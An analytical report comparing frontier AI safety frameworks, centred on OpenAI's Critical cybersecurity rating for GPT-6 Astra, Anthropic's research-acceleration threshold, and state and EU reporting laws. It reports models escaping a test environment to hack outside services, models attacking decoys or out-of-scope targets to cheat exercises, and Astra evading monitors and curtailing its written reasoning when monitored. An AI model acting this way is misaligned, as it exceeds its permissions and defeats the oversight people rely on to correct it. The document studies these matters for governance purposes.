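This disagreement matters because a redacted report needs outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model covered in the report has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic places a borderline model just below the threshold, no review is required, even though a second opinion would be most useful then. METR was able to examine the August report because Anthropic gave it access. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not used its own power to request a review.

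### A threshold met on expectation

On 2 November, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned sale of shares. METR published its assessment three days later. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

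Anthropic announced its decision in another filing on 10 November. It said it had met the threshold, citing its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

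The word "expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast. This is an advantage because a company that waits several model generations to confirm a doubling may by then have much more powerful models. Observation alone might also take some time to confirm or rule out a doubling, since METR's estimates range from well below a factor of two to well above it. The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect the internal forecasts behind Anthropic's determination.

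The policy did not then require Anthropic to stop development. The plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment tests and better internal red-teaming. Anthropic says it will do these things, but several were already under way, and many of the details are in a roadmap of goals that it can revise.

Anthropic must also discuss the threshold in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, and say whether it believes it meets the safety standard it recommends for the industry. To meet that standard, a developer would have to show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them in that way. If Anthropic falls short, it must acknowledge this, but it does not have to pause.

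The rule on outside review is less clear. It applies to reports that cover a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but said its newest released model had not. Anthropic could therefore argue that it had no highly capable model yet, although it also promises externally reviewed reports in its separate plan for this threshold.

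Anthropic has promised to delay development or deployment in two situations involving highly capable models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It must then delay until its protections match theirs.

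Neither situation seems likely to have applied in November. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. OpenAI's threshold is different, but the rating makes it hard to find clear evidence that Anthropic was alone. Strong evidence that every competitor was safe would be even harder to find. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its leaders.

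Before version 3, Anthropic's policy required the company to meet certain safeguards or pause in response to a dramatic acceleration. The newer policy applies earlier, because it counts an expected acceleration, but it imposes a weaker obligation.

### Google DeepMind's lower tier

Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026). Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research.

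Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are significant but less than severe. The name is easy to confuse with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which carry that company's firmest rules, whereas Google's tracked levels are its lower tier. There are two so far:

- A model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that could cause significant harm.
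- A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The wording of the stealth level puts the burden of proof on Google, which can act without first showing that a model would undermine control. Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Misalignment was a loosely defined, exploratory area in the previous version of the framework, and it now has a threshold and a procedure.

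Google gives manipulation a Critical level but marks it "exploratory" because research on the danger is at an early stage. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. Testing for this would be difficult, but the provisional threshold commits Google to a process that OpenAI does not have for persuasion, and Google can correct the threshold later.

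### Google's alarms and response plans

Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for some small, low-risk releases. For later versions, it first checks for "meaningful new capabilities" or large improvements in performance. If it finds any and believes they could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough, it repeats the full assessment.

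This check could catch an emergent capability if it affects general benchmarks or the other information that Google examines. The full assessment then measures how close the model is to the listed levels. It relies on "early warning evaluations", which are tests based on particular threats, and Google tries to give the model the tools and computing power that users are likely to have.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the Critical level before the next full assessment. Google can test more often or move the threshold if progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small.

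When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes the risk and prepares a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the Critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it, so the quality of the analysis matters a great deal.

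Google recommends a security level for each Critical level, using a scale developed by the research organization RAND. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for models that could replace any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. For misuse, it recommends "2+", which is level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google may accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies use for similar models.

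Google writes that it may choose the other safeguards only when a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. The procedure is set in advance. Staff develop and test safeguards and assess the remaining risk, which an internal governance body must find acceptable before an external release. For a Critical level, Google also needs a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risk enough.

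Google's response at its threshold for accelerated research is more cautious than Anthropic's, but a model may reach that threshold later. Google requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and that progress has substantially sped up as a result, while Anthropic can act on an expected doubling of the pace. Google's alert threshold may make up for some of this delay.

The largest gap concerns capabilities that Google has not listed. If a model reaches none of the tracked or Critical levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This reasoning holds only if the levels cover every important route to harm. Google says it continues to look for other areas of risk and reviews the framework at least once a year, but it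 does not commit to holding back a model while studying an unfamiliar ability.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a revised version of its own that August. The table compares those editions, and later ones may differ.

| Company | Route for adding a capability | Interim measures without a threshold | Required response for listed risks | Deadline for a new capability |
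|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Threat-modeling exercises with internal and outside experts | None specific to the capability | High: no release, with access limited to a core research team. Critical: stop development | None |
| Microsoft | A discussion every six months of how to improve the framework, with senior review of any change | The company's general rules for AI | Further review and safeguards at High or Critical; a pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk | None for a decision, only for the discussion |
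| Amazon | A review of the framework at least once a year | None specific to the capability | No deployment above a threshold without appropriate safeguards | None for a decision, only for the review |
| xAI | General revision of the framework | Optional emergency steps, such as shutting down a system | Before deployment, answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and lie less than half the time on an honesty test | None |

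Meta has the clearest criteria for adding a new danger to its framework. OpenAI later adapted them and added a requirement that the risk be measurable. Because Meta has no such requirement, it can list a danger before anyone has a good test for it, although it would still need some way to judge whether a model had reached the High or Critical level.

Microsoft promises to pause if, while applying its framework, it identifies any risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. This promise is broader than a rule tied to one threshold. It could cover an unexpected capability, but Microsoft would first have to recognize that the capability poses such a risk.

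xAI's numerical limits are easy to check, but they measure how a model behaves more than what it can do. A model could become much more capable in biology and still meet the limit by refusing most dangerous requests. The limits also give little guidance about a skill that the restricted requests do not cover.

Microsoft's six-month cycle is the shortest fixed interval of the four, but models can change faster than that, as OpenAI's two self-improvement ratings eleven weeks apart showed.

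## GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical finding at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had to apply its rule on halting the development of a Critical model, although it had not yet specified the safeguards that would end the halt. OpenAI therefore had to decide what work to stop and what standard would let the work resume. It released the model four weeks later.

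### From suspicion to release

OpenAI was already slowing some of its work by then. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In response, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks.

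On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It announced this the next day, along with stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI informed the government voluntarily.

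By 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It continued with smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards. Some work on Astra already met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research had priority in the move.

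OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models being monitored, which is a smaller share of the company's total. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

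OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI said on 1 September that it had paused training for two weeks after the July incident to strengthen its infrastructure. This was not the halt required by the framework, although on 18 August OpenAI had given both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. The measures it tied most directly to the Critical finding were narrower: it paused noncompliant Astra work and monitored all of Astra's tool use.

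### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from two long tests on widely used software (a browser and the core of an operating system). Astra received a goal, the source code, common research tools and web access, and could direct up to 64 copies of itself or other helper agents. Security experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

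In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it attacked lacked some of the finished product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws and build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

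These are difficult targets, and the ban on expert advice makes the results more convincing. The browser test, however, involved some human direction, since people noticed the missing protections and told Astra to try again. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the methods of attack because some systems may still be vulnerable. That is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

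Two products are also a small sample when the threshold refers to many well-defended systems. Other tests covered more targets, and some came from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit 22 targets resembling software used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 |
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, without source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
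| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete 10 long attack scenarios at least once | 9 | 6 |

The Sandbox Bench result is relevant to containing a model as well as to attacks on outsiders, because the benchmark's targets include the kinds of program that run a model's code or control its internet connection. Astra broke four of the five programs for running code, while Sol broke one. OpenAI notes that it does not rely on this software alone and surrounds it with further layers of isolation.

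Irregular's tests provide the best outside evidence of a large improvement. Astra solved 38 percent of the FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 15 percent for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, so an attacker could achieve more on the same budget.

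But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own results, because the Critical threshold concerns hardened systems. The two organizations may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI may also have given Astra more time and computing power, which can greatly affect cybersecurity results.

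The evidence that Astra was a major advance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it met the exact threshold for a Critical rating. OpenAI's framework allows for judgment in such cases, and the company chose the stricter rating. It had commercial reasons to avoid a Critical rating, which brought obligations during development as well as before release. But a reputation for building the most powerful models also has commercial value.

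### The safeguards at release

OpenAI prepared for the danger that malicious people would use Astra to attack important systems, and the danger that the model would take harmful action without permission. It needed protection against both before release, and against the model's actions during development too.

To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added automated filters and treated suspicious accounts more strictly. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks in the combined system and found none severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it then added protections against them.

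Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw when users had ordinary access, and 92 percent when they had access through Daybreak Blue, a program for approved security workers. The restrictions on ordinary access also hinder defenders, who often need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would block some legitimate work.

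The evidence about Astra's own conduct is mixed. OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking exercises and placed decoy systems nearby, so that a model could cheat by attacking the decoys. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But in the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

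Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses. OpenAI's internal system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The combined hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack, but a model that already had a working exploit could do damage much faster. The monitor for outside customers runs alongside the model and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

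Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI acknowledged at release in its *Safety overview* (2026). When researchers instructed Astra to sabotage a replica of OpenAI's systems and hide what it was doing, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that summons security staff. A more sensitive monitor that could see all its actions caught almost every attempt.

In a related experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy and said that a monitor would read its reasoning but not its actions. Although nobody had asked Astra to evade the monitor, it wrote less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack. This suggests that OpenAI can still monitor Astra effectively if it checks the model's actions, but should not depend on what Astra writes about its intentions.

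The Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. The system card contains only a summary of that report.

### Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule

OpenAI has a reasonable case that it complied. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced new controls on the same day it announced its suspicion about Astra. If those controls amounted to a Critical standard, the required halt ended almost immediately. The framework separately requires sufficient safeguards during development, and pausing work that fell short of the new controls was a direct way to provide them.

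OpenAI could also argue that the requirement to halt did not yet apply. It covers models that have reached the Critical threshold, and on 7 August the company knew only that Astra might have reached it. Version 2 requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not expressly require a halt for them.

The first argument against OpenAI is that on 7 August it named types of control, such as isolation and encryption, without publishing how strong they had to be. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that in the weeks after the July incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. It later said it had held back larger runs while it "established higher bars" for their training environment. OpenAI was therefore still developing part of its standard while some Astra training continued. An instruction to halt further development, read literally,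 would have stopped that training too.

The order of events also made compliance hard to check. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it declared Astra Critical and six days before it published the system card. When the run restarted, outsiders had only a general description of the new security requirements, so they could not tell whether the run met them.

A complete halt would have blocked the tests OpenAI needed to learn what Astra could do and whether the safeguards worked, because the halt rule has no exception for them. Holding back the largest run while continuing smaller ones seems a sensible compromise, especially since OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. But the company devised this compromise during the event, and nothing in the framework had described it in advance.

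OpenAI probably complied with the wording of the rule, which requires it only to specify safeguards and lets it decide what they are. Whether it complied would be clearer if OpenAI published the Safety Advisory Group's decision. OpenAI commits in the framework to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so an internal record should show when the group accepted the new controls as adequate for a Critical model. OpenAI did not describe those controls as a Critical standard in its posts of 7 and 18 August.

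### The update that did not come in time

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had almost sixteen months between publishing version 2 and the first warning about Astra.

OpenAI appears not to have updated the framework before the threshold was crossed. When it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September 2026, its announcement still linked the framework's name to the page introducing version 2. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, had also left version 2 in place. The update promised in August was therefore already later than the company had expected.

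OpenAI had said it expected the update, which is weaker than promising it, but its halt rule depended on the missing Critical standard. The company was better prepared in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold in biology. Version 2 already contained a High standard, and OpenAI described its additional precautions while the models were still approaching the threshold.

The speed of progress may explain the difference. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it suspected that it had a Critical one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected." Constantin reports that OpenAI said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

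Astra's cybersecurity skill may therefore have been emergent in level but not in kind. OpenAI had listed hacking as a danger since 2023, but its planning suggests it did not expect a Critical model so soon. This evidence is indirect, since a company can foresee a capability and still revise its policy late.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

At the end of July, about a week before the Astra finding, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI reportedly divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before a planned sale of shares, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

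OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response on 18 August.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, but they differ on whether a preparedness team still exists around those leaders. Constantin is mainly concerned that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI's answer partly addresses this, because one executive oversees all three subjects, but it does not show how closely the staff below her work together.

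Coordination matters because some dangers span more than one subject. Astra's hacking skill is more dangerous because the model can work alone for many hours, and its ability to hide deliberate mistakes could also affect its ratings in biology and self-improvement. If the *Financial Times* has the date right, OpenAI still identified a possible Critical capability about a week after the change. This is only weak evidence that the new arrangement works, since the company had presumably designed many of the tests beforehand.

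### OpenAI's proposals since the release

OpenAI has since described stricter practices but has not put them into a new version of its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would be broader than the halt rule because it would apply even when a model had not reached Critical. OpenAI presented its guidelines as an early step and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them.

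On 17 November, OpenAI released two more models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, sets out the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely before and during internal use, and adds protection against misuse for public release. The document brings safeguards for training and deployment together, as OpenAI had promised in August, but the company presents it as an explanation of its practices, not a revised framework.

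OpenAI also began to argue for limits on the whole industry. On 23 November, Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported a proposal to base such limits on a measure of a model's intelligence. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

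*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards at each new threshold before continuing. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. This would extend the idea behind OpenAI's halt rule to its competitors, which could reduce the commercial cost of stopping. But Altman and Brockman did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check, so the industry could face the same uncertainty OpenAI faced with Astra.

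## How flagged capabilities are reported to the public and to regulators

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient after reviewing an internal report that it has published only in summary. Staff normally write detailed reports for the people who decide on a release, and the company then publishes a selection of the findings. Regulators in California and the European Union are entitled to more information than the public. A few outside evaluators have also begun working inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

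### From internal reports to the system card

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group with the results of the automated tests and any deep dives for each Tracked Category. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections, the remaining risk and any important limitations in the evidence.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is rated High or above, it also promises to publish information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the internal reports, the advisory group's recommendation or any disagreement within the group.

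A dangerous ability in a model that OpenAI uses only internally may therefore never appear in a system card. The promise to publish results also covers only Tracked Categories. OpenAI commits to sharing summaries for Research Categories where feasible, and it makes no specific promise about capabilities outside both lists. The Astra card goes well beyond this minimum. For example, it reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning, an ability outside the Tracked Categories.

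Preventing attacks is a stronger reason to withhold safety evidence than protecting intellectual property, but readers of a summary cannot always tell which reason applied.

### Revisions to the Astra card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised it on three dates that month. OpenAI lists six changes in the card's change log, including the caution about alignment evidence that it added on 9 September.

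On the same day, OpenAI rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. The new text stresses that OpenAI measured only the metagaming that Astra put into words. OpenAI also removed a chart comparing earlier results "to reduce confusion".

On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had configured the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions. Another appendix introduced the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and one added a week later introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

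None of the changes listed in the card's change log altered a Preparedness rating. But someone who read the card on launch day saw incorrect medical scores and a less cautious account of the alignment evidence. The log shows such corrections, although its HealthBench entry gives neither the old scores nor the size of the error.

OpenAI notes that the card's figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch. Anyone looking for a sudden gain in ability therefore has to check that the older and newer models took the same test and that the scores come from the intended version of each.

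### What the laws require

California, the European Union and New York have each turned parts of this reporting into legal duties.

| | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | EU AI Act, with its code of practice | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must developers look beyond a fixed list of risks? | No | Yes | No |
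| Must they act on what they find? | They must follow their own published framework | They must bring risks down to an acceptable level | They must follow their own published framework |
| Main deadlines | A report with each new model; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A framework two weeks before release and a report by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours |
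| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

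Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, assesses models and applies safeguards, but the state does not choose the thresholds or approve the safeguards. The act therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but not more precise. If a company writes in its framework that it will "consider" further measures, the attorney general has little to enforce.

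Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries give the state some information about models that have no system card.

The duty to report incidents also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Discovering a dangerous new ability during testing does not count as an incident. In published documents, developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

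The EU has gone further. Its code of practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, and the Commission can fine providers that breach them. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also search systematically for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so testing only for risks they have already identified isn't enough.

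Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again. The signatory's framework must describe in advance, at a high level, the safeguards it would need at each risk tier. This partly addresses the problem of companies flagging a danger before deciding how to respond, although a high-level description can still leave most of that decision for later.

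In the framework, the company must also estimate when it expects a model to exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Such an estimate is close to the recorded forecast that outsiders would need to judge whether a capability was emergent. If OpenAI made one for the top cybersecurity tier before August, the EU's AI Office could compare the estimated date with the Astra finding. The public summary of OpenAI's framework contains no such estimates, so other readers cannot make that comparison.

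The AI Office also needs enough staff to use this information. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended creating a technical foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years, which could leave the office with less attention for each one.

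The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and lawmakers agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended act still sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

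### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is the company's official framework under the California act and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law.

In the governance framework, OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework could therefore cover a capability that is too limited for the Preparedness Framework.

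For cyberattacks, the second and third tiers of OpenAI's governance framework closely follow High and Critical, but the framework has no explicit equivalent of the rule that stops development of a Critical model. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. This promise probably has more legal force than the rule on stopping development, because California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act.

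The term "Research Category" does not appear in the governance framework, although all five subjects do.

| Research Category | Where the subject appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Loss of control: the tiers rise from multi-step tasks to long periods of independent work | Exploratory |
| Sandbagging | Loss of control: a Tier 1 example is subtle underperformance on instruction | Exploratory |
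| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Loss of control: a Tier 3 example is acquiring resources despite countermeasures | Exploratory |
| Undermining Safeguards | Loss of control: Tier 2 includes reliably evading detection | Exploratory |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Weapons: OpenAI discusses the risk, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only chemical and biological threats | Further research |

OpenAI writes that the exploratory tiers "may evolve substantially" and leaves out the specific responses in the Preparedness Framework. But the rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk covers loss of control as a whole, and OpenAI does not label that rule "potential". That rule is arguably the firmer commitment, though OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

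Astra shows how hard the exploratory tiers are to apply. It can hide deliberate mistakes when instructed, which resembles part of Tier 2. But Tier 2 calls for reliable evasion across a variety of tests, and in the sabotage tests Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors only sometimes. OpenAI could reasonably place the model in Tier 2 or below it.

The governance framework commits OpenAI to publishing material changes within 30 days, with reasons. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not have to update them if the models' capabilities have not materially changed, if the models are similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a model that OpenAI is about to surpass, but people may keep using the older model after the new one is released.

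### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

METR has described some of the resulting changes. In a review of OpenAI's work on its open-weight gpt-oss models, METR (2025) had discussed how OpenAI responded to a request for clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the company's paper, which it considered confidential. Sato, who works at METR, says the cuts to its GPT-5 report included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR says its conclusions did not change in either case, which is somewhat reassuring, but readers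 could not check this.

Companies had even more freedom in a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Participants could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

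In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access", aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, use its equipment and have access to internal tools. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR may disclose that Anthropic has used this power and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material.

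METR used that right in its heavily redacted assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. This gives readers at least a fair idea of what is missing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The program involves four organizations, each with its own subject:

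- Apollo Research is examining whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Its team of six will stay for four months.
- Goodfire is analyzing the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
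- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI focused these first assessments on alignment and safeguards, so none of the four assessors is mainly responsible for checking the company's capability ratings. METR is the most likely to find something nobody listed, because it can set its own priorities within the agreed training run.

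Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can see the report before publication and ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

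Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This seriously limits public reporting on emergent capabilities, which may well appear first in unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so people with authority over OpenAI would at least learn of a problem that could not be made public.

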